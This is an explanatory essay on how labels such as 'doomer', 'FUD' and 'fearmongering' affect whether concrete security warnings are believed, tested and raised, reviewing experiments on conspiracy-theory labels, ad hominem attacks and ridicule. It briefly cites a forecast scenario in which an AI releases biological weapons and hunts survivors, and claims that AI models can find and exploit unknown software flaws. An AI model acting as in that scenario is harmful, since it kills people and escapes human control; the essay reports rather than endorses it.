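# How labels like fearmongering and doomerism affect the hearing given to concrete security warnings

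## What are these labels, and what makes a security warning concrete?

A dismissive label is a word or phrase that marks a warning, or the person giving it, as not worth examining. In disputes about computer security and artificial intelligence, the common ones are "fearmongering", "alarmist", "hype", "theoretical", "doomer" and "FUD", which stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt. People who use these words often have grounds for them, since security companies sell protection against the dangers they describe, and many predicted digital disasters never happened. People whose warnings are labelled this way reply that a label lets listeners dismiss a true warning without checking it. Both can happen, and which is more likely depends a good deal on what the warner claimed.

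The same person may believe both that AI will destroy us and that a particular model, given specified access and time, can find and exploit an unknown flaw in a particular program. The same critic may call both claims doomerism. But a sceptic with a computer and the specified access can check the second claim within days, which nobody can do for the first.

### The parts of a concrete warning

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept demonstrates that a vulnerability can be used. Researchers make one to convince people, not to cause harm, so it might open the calculator on the target machine where a criminal's exploit would install ransomware.

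A concrete security warning has five parts. The first is the system, preferably identified down to the version, because a flaw in one release may be absent from the next. The second is the attacker's starting access, which could be the source code, an ordinary account on the machine or only a network connection. For an AI model, starting access also includes its tools, time and computing budget. This part changes the meaning of a warning the most, since an attack that requires an administrator's password is much less serious than one that anyone on the internet can launch. The third part is the action, here finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The fourth is a result that a third party can observe, such as the program crashing, running the attacker's commands or releasing a file that should have stayed private. The fifth is a test that could fail.

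The word "can" complicates that test. One success proves that the model can do it, but a failure may just be bad luck, so if the warner can always ask for another try, no result could refute the claim. Stating a success rate and a time limit fixes this. For example, the claim might be that the model succeeds in at least half of its attempts, at ten hours each. If that were true, the chance of ten independent failures in a row would be at most 1 in 1,024, and a reader who saw ten failures could fairly drop the claim. The tester also has to check that the flaw was previously unknown, because the claim is about discovery and reproducing a published bug report shows only recall.

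A warning can be vivid and detailed without being concrete, because there may be no way to test it yet. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), quotes an ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The passage gives a date, a weapon and a method of delivery, but no one can test it before then. Probabilities are even harder to refute. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction between one in five and one in three, and humanity's survival would be consistent with either figure.

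Being concrete doesn't make the claim about the program truer or more important than the claim about destruction, since a concrete warning can be false, or true but trivial. Concreteness also depends on the audience. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells a program's maker about a flaw first and publishes the details after a fix or an agreed delay, so for a while the public has only a vague version of the maker's concrete warning. A critic may therefore be right that an early public announcement is vague but wrong to assume that no one has identified a specific flaw. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes every detail at once, which gives the public the same information as the maker but also informs attackers.

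### Where the words come from

A monger is a trader, as in "fishmonger", so a fearmonger deals in fear. "Alarmist" comes from "alarm", which comes from the Italian call to arms, *all'arme*, and describes someone who raises the alarm too readily. "Hype" is American slang for inflated publicity. "Theoretical" is the most polite of these labels, because a speaker who uses it grants that the reasoning may be sound but denies that anyone could carry out the attack.

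FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, has a better-documented history. Writers were using the three words together in one phrase by the 1920s, but not about computers or selling. In 1975 a clothing trade magazine used the abbreviation for the nervousness that holds back both customers and salespeople. Around the same time Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM to found a rival computer company, gave the term its present sense. He used it for the "fear, uncertainty and doubt that IBM sales people instill" in customers considering an Amdahl machine. The complaint is about vagueness as much as falsehood, because a customer cannot check a hint that an unfamiliar product might be a mistake.

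By the 1990s, Microsoft was the usual target of the label. Caldera, a small software company, sued Microsoft in 1996 and listed FUD among Microsoft's anti-competitive practices. They settled in 2000 for $280 million, a sum that became public in 2009. Sometimes the word is a plain description. According to a leaked internal memo, the fuel company Caltex Australia wanted to use FUD to shake its franchisees' confidence and get a better deal from them, though senior managers said the memo did not reflect company principles.

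In an early example from phone security, Apple argued in 2009 that jailbreaking, which removes the iPhone's built-in software restrictions, could allow hackers to crash mobile phone towers. Fred von Lohmann of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this a "kind of theoretical threat" and "more FUD than truth". In calling the threat theoretical he was objecting to the lack of proof, and in calling it FUD he was also bringing in Apple's interest in keeping its phones locked. Only testing could show whether a jailbroken phone could crash a tower, and neither label answers that question.

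"Doomer" is a newer label. The word researcher Barry Popik found it only rarely before 2005, when members of a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to decline for good, took it up. Within seven months, people had used it to classify others by their forecasts, to describe themselves and to insult those who disagreed with them. In February, one member proposed sorting the board's best posters into optimists, moderates and doomers, who thought it "all over for the human race". In March, another member refused to let a man call himself a doomer because doomers "slink into their holes", while he had written a book and hundreds of posts. Some members wore the name cheerfully, and an August thread was titled "Being a happy doomer". An Urban Dictionary entry from September mocked doomers' reasoning: "I used to be a doomer, but then I remembered how to add."

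People then applied it to house prices and later to climate change. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a young man in dark clothes who had stopped trying. Arguments over a 2019 *New Yorker* essay by Jonathan Franzen, who doubted that anyone could still avert climate catastrophe, then introduced the word to general readers. Giving up is central to most of these uses.

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can get a person called a doomer in the AI debate: that extinction through AI is plausible enough to justify costly precautions, that it is highly probable, and that it is inevitable and not worth resisting. By its account, the third view, which resembles climate fatalism, is uncommon among people who worry about AI. AISafety.info shares the worry, so it has an interest in saying this, but people who campaign for regulation are unlikely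 to be fatalists. The page also reports a finer scale by Rob Bensinger, based on the chance of doom a person assigns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. The scale runs from "AGI risk fractionalists" (below 2%) through "AGI-wary" (about 2 to 20%) and "AGI-alarmed" (about 20 to 80%) to "AGI-grim" (above 80%). No such replacement for "doomer" has caught on.

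Few people who are called doomers use the word for themselves. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, said in TechTarget's interview *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard anyone in AI safety do so. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces a December 2025 article for *MIT Technology Review*, likewise reports that many of them prefer "advocates for AI safety". The podcaster Liron Shapira, however, accepts the name, and in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* he says that "Fearmongering gets a bad rap". He estimates a 50% chance that civilisation ends by 2040, which makes him alarmed rather than grim on Bensinger's scale.

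That mismatch is typical. *some reasons to not say doomer*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author took the word to mean someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, then asked around at a party and got several other definitions. The essay's main objection is that the word turns a belief, which people can revise when the evidence changes, into an identity they defend. It offers no measurements, and defenders of the word can reasonably reply that they need some name for a group of people with shared beliefs and a political programme, and that the suggested substitute, "AI pessimist", would also include critics of AI who think the talk of extinction is nonsense.

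### Motive, trait, evidence and group

Speakers use these labels to make four different charges. A motive charge is that the warner gains from alarm. A clear example is the remark that warnings about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model were "fear-based marketing". A trait charge is that the warner is gloomy, careless or irrational. An evidence charge is that the warner's claim is unproven or inflated. A group charge is that the warner belongs to a certain camp, so listeners can judge the warning by their opinion of that camp.

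| Label | What the speaker means | Usual charge | What would make the label fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearmongering | The warner trades in fear | Motive | The warner profits from alarm and overstates the danger |
| FUD | The warner spreads vague worry to sell or to win | Motive, evidence | An interested party hints at dangers that nobody can check |
| Alarmist | The warner raises the alarm too readily | Trait | A record of alarms that came to nothing |
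| Hype | The claim is bigger than the facts | Evidence, often motive | A demonstration falls well short of the announcement |
| Theoretical | Nobody could carry out the attack in practice | Evidence | Competent people try to build an exploit and fail |
| Doomer | The warner is a pessimist, or one of the pessimists | Trait, group | The person expects catastrophe whatever the evidence |

A proof of concept can refute only the evidence charge. The other charges may be correct even when the warning is too. IBM's sales staff gained from every doubt about Amdahl's machines, but any particular doubt could still have been justified. A listener who can't run the test may sensibly consider motive or past record when deciding whom to trust, but neither affects whether the program has the flaw.

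People who use one of these labels often make several accusations at once. In spring 2023, *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, gave a checklist for spotting an AI doomer. According to the list, doomers make up scenarios and offer no evidence for them (evidence), have consumed too much science fiction (trait), believe that only they and a few "chosen ones" can stop the danger (group), and want money for their efforts (motive). Weiss-Blatt applied the label more strictly than most people do, requiring a person to meet every criterion. By that standard, Weiss-Blatt concluded that the AI critic Gary Marcus, who had asked whether worrying about misinformation made him a doomer, was not one.

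The same article also shows how a security claim becomes part of a larger dispute. Under the heading of panic marketing, Weiss-Blatt quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on "lights out for all of us" and then on his worry that AI models could "be used for offensive cyberattacks". The cyberattack remark, as Altman worded it, was not concrete because it named no target, starting access or test. But it was the only item in the collection that somebody could have made concrete by adding those details, and nothing in the heading distinguishes it from the rest.

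By 2026 politicians were using labels that combined several accusations. Axios reporter Zachary Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes how David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributed AI alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. The label combines a trait, a money motive and a political camp. Trump preferred "hoax", which both denies the evidence and alleges bad faith. People who give warnings also label their opponents. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (David Futrelle, 2026) uses "deniers" in its title.

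A label is dismissive when it is used in place of an argument, but it can also accompany one. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the term "criti-hype" to extinction warnings by two AI researchers, one who had just resigned from Anthropic and one who still worked there. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the term for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour does not doubt that both men are sincere. His charge about motive is against the industry, which he says attracts investment when people think its product is powerful enough to end the world. He then argues that language models have no goals of their own in the sense the extinction theory requires. Readers can judge that argument separately from the headline.

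### The five steps of a hearing

The hearing a warning gets includes whether people notice it, believe it, test it, act on it and repeat it. Suppose a researcher writes to the volunteers who maintain a widely used image library, reports that a model has found a flaw in it, and attaches a proof of concept. One of the volunteers has to open the message among all the others and judge whether the report is credible. Testing it means running the attached file against a clean copy of the library. Acting on it means writing the fix and, for the library's users, installing it. Repeating it means passing the warning on, and it also includes the researcher's decision about whether to report the next flaw.

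These steps need not come in order, and a label may affect one without affecting the others. A maintainer who thinks the researcher is a hype merchant can still run the file in five minutes, after which that opinion no longer matters. A company may install the fix because its insurer requires prompt updates, without having any view on the danger. Public ridicule can also make people less likely to believe a warning but more likely to notice it. When Trump told thousands of executives and investors by speakerphone that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", he is unlikely to have made those fears less known.

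The interviews behind *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* suggest a similar split, at least for the broad claim. Sacks had declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and some of the 20 people interviewed complained that those in power were pushing policy the wrong way. In their view action had suffered, but they kept making their case. The interviewees included a Nobel laureate and a Turing Award winner, however, and a junior engineer reporting a bug to a sceptical manager has less standing to rely on.

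Evidence about one step is therefore weak evidence about another. An experiment that asks readers how much they believe a claim measures their belief a few minutes after reading, and cannot show whether a maintainer would have run the test. Update records show whether people acted, but little about what they believed. Repetition is the hardest step to observe, because there is no record of a warning that someone decided not to send.

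## Does a dismissive label make people believe a claim less?

No one seems to have tested this directly by showing people the same AI security claim with and without the word "doomer" or "fearmongering" and comparing how far they believe it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, does mention "doomer" as an example of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal. *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* traces how climate sceptics came to accuse climate scientists of alarmism around 1990. Such work shows who uses a label and against whom, but it doesn't measure what readers believe afterwards.

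Experiments on AI risk have varied the warning but have not tested what happens when somebody calls the warner a doomer. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, among 1,063 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments with 10,800 people on whether predictions of doom draw attention away from present problems.

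The closest evidence comes from research on personal attacks against scientists and on the phrase "conspiracy theory", which is a dismissive label like "doomer" and "fearmongering". Personal attacks make the same kind of accusation about motives or character, but in a full sentence. The match is imperfect because a concrete security warning comes with a test that could prove it wrong, while believers in a conspiracy theory can explain missing evidence as part of the secret plot.

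### Wood's two experiments

Scholars in several fields had long written that calling something a conspiracy theory discredits it, but nobody had measured the effect. Wood (2016) predicted such an effect in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* and registered the prediction in advance.

In the first experiment, 150 Americans judged how likely a list of claims was. Fifteen were general suspicions, for example that the government carries out or permits terrorism on its own soil and disguises its part in it. Five described things American officials had really done, such as mind-control experiments on citizens without their consent. Wood called every item a "conspiracy theory" for 67 of the participants and an "idea" for the other 83. On a scale from 1 to 5, the general suspicions averaged 2.46 under both labels. The real conspiracies averaged 3.34 when called conspiracy theories and 3.23 when called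 ideas. Wood had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, but this one was small and well within chance.

Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment because participants might already have had settled opinions about mind control and UFOs. 802 Americans read a short news article in which Canada's governing Conservative party denied misusing public money to fund its re-election campaign. The headline contained the words "Conspiracy Theories" for 404 of them and "Corruption Allegations" for the other 398, and the rest of the article was identical. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely, plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the accusations were. The average was 4.81 under the conspiracy headline and 4.89 under the corruption headline.

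That difference of 0.08 could also be due to chance. The confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a gain of 0.07 points to a loss of 0.23. So the label may have lowered the accusations' ratings, but probably by no more than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. When Wood excluded 156 people who had confused the two politicians in the article, the difference grew to 0.12 but could still be due to chance. People who generally suspect conspiracies rated the accusations higher, but the label made no more difference to them than to anyone else.

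One weakness is that the comparison headline used the word "allegation," which already implies that the charge is unproven. If both headlines lowered belief, comparing them would understate the effect of each. Wood also worried that left-leaning participants might have ignored the label because it protected a conservative party. But the sample included plenty of conservatives, and few Americans care much about Canadian politics.

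Wood offered several explanations for the missing effect. Films and television make conspiracies exciting, so the phrase "conspiracy theory" may attract some readers while it puts off others. Politicians have also used it to dismiss ordinary accusations of corruption, and this overuse may have weakened it. If the missing effect depends on the excitement, it wouldn't carry over to "fearmongering", which has no such appeal. Overuse could weaken any of these labels.

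Wood also suggested that the label might harm the theorist's reputation without making the theory less believable. Newer evidence fits this idea. In *The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories*, Gundersen, Biddlestone and Kunst (2025) asked 418 Americans to judge fictional people. Participants rated characters who believed or spread conspiracy theories as less competent, moral and warm, and were less willing to associate with them. The prospect of being judged this way could keep people quiet even if the label never changed any reader's mind about the claim.

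*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 25 studies, lists three comparisons of labelled and unlabelled claims, none of which shows a significant effect. All three comparisons are Wood's, so the review adds no independent support for that result.

### Does the disbelief come first?

People may also use a dismissive label because they already disbelieve the claim. That could explain why labelled claims are unpopular, even if the labels don't reduce belief. In *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021) ran four studies to test whether the label causes disbelief and whether disbelief leads people to use the label.

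Study 1 repeated Wood's first experiment with more questions. Douglas and colleagues gave 170 Americans ten statements, calling them conspiracy theories for half the participants and ideas for the rest. Participants said how likely they found each statement and whether they agreed with it. They also said whether other people would take it seriously, dismiss it or ridicule those who believed it. Across the seven questions and two sets of statements, thirteen of the fourteen comparisons showed no significant difference between the two groups.

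In the remaining comparison, participants rated the likelihood of Wood's historical items at 3.19 out of 5 with the label and 3.47 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. But fourteen independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would yield at least one about half the time (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Participants also agreed with the same statements almost equally, at 2.96 with the label and 2.92 without. Douglas and colleagues were right to give this exception little weight. With only 85 people in each group, though, the study would have missed a drop in belief of a fifth of a standard deviation, the size Wood's second experiment aimed to detect, about three times in four.

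At the end of Study 1, Douglas and colleagues asked participants which term the questions had used. Only one person in the "conspiracy theory" group got this wrong, but 42 of the 85 people in the "idea" group remembered reading "conspiracy theories", apparently because they had supplied the label themselves. If so, experiments of this type would find little difference between the groups even if the label were powerful, because many people in the group not shown the label would have it in mind anyway. People who have heard a lot about AI doom may likewise think of a new AI warning as "doomer" before any critic calls it that.

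When Douglas and colleagues removed everyone who had failed the check, they still found no difference. This offers limited reassurance, because the removal took out almost half of one group and hardly anyone from the other. The people left in the "idea" group were those to whom the phrase had not occurred, so membership of the two groups was no longer random.

The other three studies examined whether disbelieving a claim makes people more likely to apply the label. In Study 2, 199 people, mostly students at a British university, rated how much they agreed with various statements and how far they would call each one a conspiracy theory. The less they agreed, the more they favoured the label. The link was weak, with correlations of −0.17 and −0.22 for the two sets of statements, so disagreement accounted for 3 to 5% of the variation in labelling.

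Study 3 showed 150 Americans pairs of statements, one more believable than the other. In one pair, one statement blamed the US government for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the other blamed it for the 2004 Asian tsunami. Participants rated how far each statement counted as a conspiracy theory on a five-point scale. The more believable statements averaged 3.34 and the less believable ones 4.10. Some participants may have guessed the study's purpose because they saw both statements in each pair. To avoid this, Study 4 showed 151 other Americans either only the believable or only the unbelievable statements from four of the pairs. The averages were 3.40 and 4.13, a gap almost as large as in Study 3.

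Some of that gap probably comes from the meaning of the phrase. In one pair of claims in Study 4, drug companies either conduct risky research that can harm the public or deliberately spread diseases. The second claim is harder to believe, but it also describes much more of a conspiracy. This pair produced the biggest difference in labelling, 2.81 against 4.17. The pair about Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 is a fairer comparison, because in both versions the Malaysian government hides the truth, either that North Korea hijacked the plane or that a black hole consumed it. Participants rated the hijacking 4.05 and the black hole 4.60. Since the alleged cover-up was the same, disbelief is the most likely reason for this difference, which is less than half as large as the one for the drug companies.

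Prims (2024), in *Call it a conspiracy*, found the same pattern among believers. In the first of two studies, 254 people read summaries of twenty news articles, ten of which contained a conspiracy theory, and had to say which ones did. They had particular trouble spotting theories they believed, especially when they answered fast. In the second study, participants who were given a definition and asked to apply it became better at recognising their own beliefs as conspiracy theories, but they continued to believe them.

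So there is decent evidence that disbelief leads people to choose the label. But the label could also lead to disbelief. One person might doubt a warning and call it hype, and a second person who trusts the first might then doubt it too. Douglas and colleagues suggest that the label might sway an audience when it comes from a credible member of the audience's own group. But then most of the influence comes from the speaker's reputation, and an engineer who said "I don't believe it" might have had the same influence without any label.

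### A survey that found an effect

Critics have argued that Wood's conclusion covers too little. A speaker can use the phrase to lower someone's standing or end a discussion without changing what anybody believes, they say, and an anonymous questionnaire can't detect that. They also called Wood's prompt weak, describing it as a single mention midway through the article. Wood did use the phrase only once, but in the headline, where readers were least likely to miss it.

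The same critics ran their own survey of 1,000 American adults about the 1963 assassination of President John F. Kennedy. They chose a subject on which most Americans already had an opinion, expecting that opinion to be hard to shift with a change of wording. Each participant saw one of three statements and rated it on a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true).

The plain statement was that the assassination involved people other than, or in addition to, Lee Harvey Oswald. A second version put "conspiracy theory" in quotation marks and called it justified. The dismissive version was that the "unjustified belief" in other participants "is just another conspiracy theory". Agreeing with this last statement meant rejecting the conspiracy, so the researchers reversed the scores, turning a 10 into a 0 and a 7 into a 3.

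Average belief in a conspiracy was 6.25 with the plain wording, 6.22 with the quotation marks and 4.78 with the dismissive wording. The share of people with strong belief (a score of 8 or more) fell from 47.8% with the plain wording to 29.6% with the dismissive wording, while the share with weak belief (2 or less) rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. The effect looks large. The drop of 1.47 points is about 15% of the scale's length, while the largest drop consistent with Wood's second experiment is about 4%.

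The reversed wording may also explain the result, because people who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. The Kennedy question came at the end of a long questionnaire, when participants may have been tired. A tendency to agree makes belief in the conspiracy look stronger with the plain wording and weaker with the dismissive wording, where "yes" counts against the conspiracy.

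How strong would the habit have to be to produce the whole gap? Suppose that the label had no effect, so that average belief was the same in both groups. Call it *b*, and let yes-saying push every average up by *y* points. The plain wording then gives

*b* + *y* = 6.25.

People with belief *b* should place the dismissive statement at 10 − *b*, and yes-saying raises that to 10 − *b* + *y*. After the researchers reverse the score, it becomes 10 − (10 − *b* + *y*), which is

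*b* − *y* = 4.78.

Adding the two equations gives 2*b* = 11.03, so *b* is about 5.5. Subtracting them gives 2*y* = 1.47, so *y* is about 0.74. A tendency to answer three-quarters of a point too high on the eleven-step scale would account for the entire result, even if nobody changed their mind about Kennedy. The version with quotation marks also fits this explanation, because it was worded in the same direction as the plain one. Yes-saying should have raised both equally, and their averages differ by only 0.03.

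Careless reading is a poorer explanation. For it alone to pull the average down to 4.78, about 59% of participants would have had to overlook that the dismissive statement was worded in the opposite direction. It could still have contributed, as could the word "unjustified", which encourages people to disagree with the belief whether or not "conspiracy theory" follows. The statement also makes two assertions at once, so someone who believes that Oswald had help and accepts that this is a conspiracy theory has no slider position that fits both views.

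None of this proves that yes-saying caused the gap, and the critics warned that other differences between the statements might have affected the answers. A fourth group could have settled much of the question by rating a reversed statement with no label, such as that Oswald acted alone. If that group's reversed average had also been near 4.8, the label would not have caused the gap. An average near 6.2 would have been good evidence that dismissive language lowers belief.

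Clearer evidence that some labels can lower belief comes from research on misinformation. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne showed 2,049 people warnings about the truth of what they were reading. The warnings reduced trust in false information whether they came from the platform, other users, an AI or fact checkers. Hameleers and Marquart found that misinformation labels could also make authentic content less credible when attached maliciously, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images. By contrast, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) told some of their 1,601 American participants that an AI had written a message, and the label did not make the message less persuasive.

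A label may lower belief when people take it to mean that the claim is false. "AI-generated" only describes where a message came from, and a "conspiracy theory" can turn out to be true. If this is right, "hype" and "debunked" should reduce belief in a security warning more than "doomer" does, because "doomer" describes the warner's outlook, not the flaw in the program. Nobody has tested this ranking.

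### Attacks on motive, record and competence

Critics of a warning often go beyond a one-word label and give a reason to distrust the person who issued it. An attack on the person making a claim is called ad hominem. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared several such attacks with a direct criticism of the evidence.

Their participants were 439 American college students and, in a second experiment, 199 adults from a survey panel. Everyone read twelve scientific claims, either unfamiliar or invented, so that few people would have a settled view. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six was followed by one sentence that attacked the scientist, the research or both. Participants rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), with instructions to judge whether the claim was true, not what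 they thought of the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then calculated how far each attack moved opinion from the average for the same claim on its own. A negative number means people found the claim less convincing.

In one example, a Dr. Martinez claims that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The table shows each type of attack as it appears in this example, along with its average shift across all twelve claims.

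| Type of attack | What participants read about Dr. Martinez | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed study | The research had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Misconduct in this study | Investigators found invented data in the foot powder research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Past misconduct | Investigators found invented data in an earlier paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker had paid Martinez as a consultant for over eight years | −0.59 | −0.83 |
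| Poor degree | The degree came from a university known for very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Sloppy | Many researchers in the field consider Martinez sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Telling people that the scientist took money from the company hurt the claim as much as telling them that the study had no control group, although Barnes and colleagues had predicted that attacks on the evidence would do the most harm. The four damaging attacks did not differ statistically from one another in either experiment. The remarks about a poor degree and sloppy work had no reliable effect. Among the adults, the conflict of interest moved opinion by about a sixth of the scale, roughly seven times as far as the remark about sloppy work did.

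Barnes and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory that divides trust into ability, benevolence and integrity. They argue that people care more about a scientist's honesty and good intentions than about the scientist's ability. This would also explain why an accusation of fraud in the study itself did no more damage than a criticism of its methods, since a second reason for distrust changes little once readers have lost trust.

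One can infer from these figures that attacking a warner's motives will hurt a security warning more than criticizing the warner's traits. Calling a warning "fear-based marketing" resembles alleging a conflict of interest, while calling a warner careless resembles the "sloppy" charge. If so, companies that sell both AI models and protection against them are more vulnerable to labels than gloomy academics. This remains an inference because Barnes and colleagues tested neither security warnings nor one-word labels.

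The wording of the attacks also weakens this inference. All four damaging attacks state a fact: a missing control group, a finding of fraud (twice) or eight years of consulting fees. The two harmless ones report an opinion or a reputation. Perhaps readers respond to specific facts and ignore gossip, whatever the subject. An experimenter could test this by swapping the level of detail. One group would read that many colleagues suspect Dr. Martinez of being in it for the money, and another that investigators found arithmetic errors in three of Martinez's earlier papers. If the vague remark about money still did more harm, the case for motive would be much stronger. Otherwise, a phrase like "fear-based marketing" might do little damage without specifics such as sales figures.

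The results do not show that participants reasoned badly, since motive can be relevant evidence for readers who can't inspect the data. People who can judge the research for themselves may weigh motive differently. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Wolters, Steel and others in which scientists thought a researcher's methods mattered far more to credibility than the funding source.

*Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments on whether people regard such attacks as fair. Participants rated open abuse as the least reasonable kind of personal attack and were more tolerant of attacks that appeared to question the speaker's expertise. In one dialogue, a museum curator says that a renovated building is safe to reopen, and a journalist answers that curators know about art but not about the safety of buildings.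 Participants rated replies like this as neither reasonable nor unreasonable, although the curator had never claimed to be an expert and the journalist had not addressed the state of the building. Many listeners may therefore consider "doomer" unfair but object less to "he isn't a security person". The ratings measured fairness, though, and people who find a remark unfair can still believe the claim less after hearing it.

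### Ridicule

Labels like "doomer" also work by mockery, and the main evidence on this comes from Hungary. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016), Orosz, Krekó and colleagues recruited 813 people and analysed the 709 who listened to all of the recordings. Everyone first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech alleging that bankers, Jews and the European Union secretly controlled Hungary's fate, and then one of four further recordings. One refuted the speech with facts and figures, and another mocked people who believe such things, mentioning believers in lizard men. A third asked for sympathy with the accused groups, and the last was a weather forecast. Participants rated their belief in the conspiracies before and after the second recording.

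Ridicule lowered belief by 0.11 standard deviations, or roughly three points on a scale 80 points wide. Rational argument lowered it by 0.13, and neither the appeal for sympathy nor the weather forecast had a significant effect. Belief ended up 0.20 standard deviations lower among people who heard the ridicule than among those who heard the forecast, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). It ended up 0.27 lower among those who heard the rational argument, which was significant. With about 175 people in each group, the difference between 0.20 and 0.27 is too small to show that argument works better than ridicule.

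However, the mocking speech made fun of the same logical flaws that the rational speech addressed, so the experiment can't show whether ridicule would have had any effect without the arguments. A one-word label comes without arguments. The targeted beliefs were also false and hateful, and Orosz and colleagues did not test whether ridicule weakens true beliefs equally well.

### From survey answers to a bug report

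All of these participants were lay readers or students, and most had no stake in the answer. The maintainer of a program reported as vulnerable has both knowledge and a stake. Judging by the scientists in the study by Wolters and colleagues, knowledge probably protects against labels. A stake could weaken or strengthen a label's effect, because a maintainer has reason to take a real flaw seriously but also reason to hope the report is wrong.

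Personal attacks had the largest effects in experiments where participants had never seen the claims before. One sentence about consulting fees can strongly influence people who have no other information. The same sentence should have less effect on a security team that has already reproduced three bugs from the same researcher, and more effect on a politician who is hearing about a new type of AI attack for the first time.

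Participants also encountered each label only once or a few times within a few minutes, whereas people in the AI debate have heard "doomer" for years. Repetition might weaken a label, as Wood suspects has happened to "conspiracy theory". It might also do harm too gradually for a short experiment to detect. Wood mentions a proposal by the psychologists Darley and Gross that a label has little effect at first but influences how people interpret later evidence. After a security warning, for example, an engineer who expects hype might blame an ambiguous crash report on a faulty test machine. Douglas and colleagues similarly suggest that labels might gradually divide people into believers and unbelievers.

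The participants also answered alone and mostly anonymously, so they could call a claim likely without anyone thinking them gullible. Wood points out that people might reject a labelled claim more readily in front of their peers. An engineer who has to argue in a meeting for spending a week on a supposed doomer's bug report does so in front of peers, so the survey results may well understate the pressure to dismiss the report.

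Finally, participants could not examine Dr. Martinez's data or search the Canadian party's accounts, so they could only form an opinion. A concrete security warning can be tested, and opinion matters mainly because it affects whether someone runs the test. A small loss of belief hardly matters when the test is quick, but it could stop a maintainer with ten other reports waiting from running a test that takes two weeks. An experiment could measure this by sending working engineers identical bug reports, some with a colleague's dismissive remark attached, and counting how many in each group ran the test.

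## Do labels keep people from raising or repeating a warning?

A label can affect a warning without changing anyone's opinion of it. Suppose an engineer suspects that an AI model could break into her company's payroll system. She has heard colleagues laugh at "doomers" and expects them to call her one if she speaks up. She might play down the danger, wait for more proof or say nothing. Her own belief stays the same, and so does everyone else's, because nobody has heard the warning.

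### How the fear of a label leads to silence

Sociologists study this kind of fear as part of stigma. Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) distinguishes people whose discrediting trait is known from people who can hide it and must keep deciding whom to tell and how much. A belief about AI is easy to hide, so the engineer can escape the label by keeping quiet. Goffman also observed that stigma spreads to a person's associates, which gives the engineer's colleagues a reason not to repeat her warning.

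In *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001), Bruce Link and Jo Phelan broke stigma into parts. People pick out a difference and name it, connect the name with a bad stereotype, separate "them" from "us", and then give the labelled people lower status and worse treatment. Link and Phelan added that this takes power. A junior engineer could lose a promotion if the head of security calls them a doomer, but would do the head of security little damage by using the same word.

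Some simple arithmetic shows how this can silence someone whose belief hasn't changed. Let *p* be the engineer's own estimate of the chance that her warning is right. If she speaks up and is right, she gains *B*. If she is wrong, she loses *C* in reputation. Speaking is worth it to her when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If an engineer would gain as much from a correct warning as she would lose from a false alarm, she speaks whenever she is more than 50% sure. If a label like "fearmongering" triples the loss from a false alarm, she has to be more than 75% sure, so she now keeps quiet when she is 60% sure.

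This also discourages people from raising weak warnings, which is useful. But a 60% chance that attackers can get into the payroll system easily justifies an afternoon of testing. A finished proof of concept brings *p* close to 1, so the label should matter less to an engineer who has one. It matters more earlier, when the engineer has only a suspicion and needs to ask for the time and access to test it.

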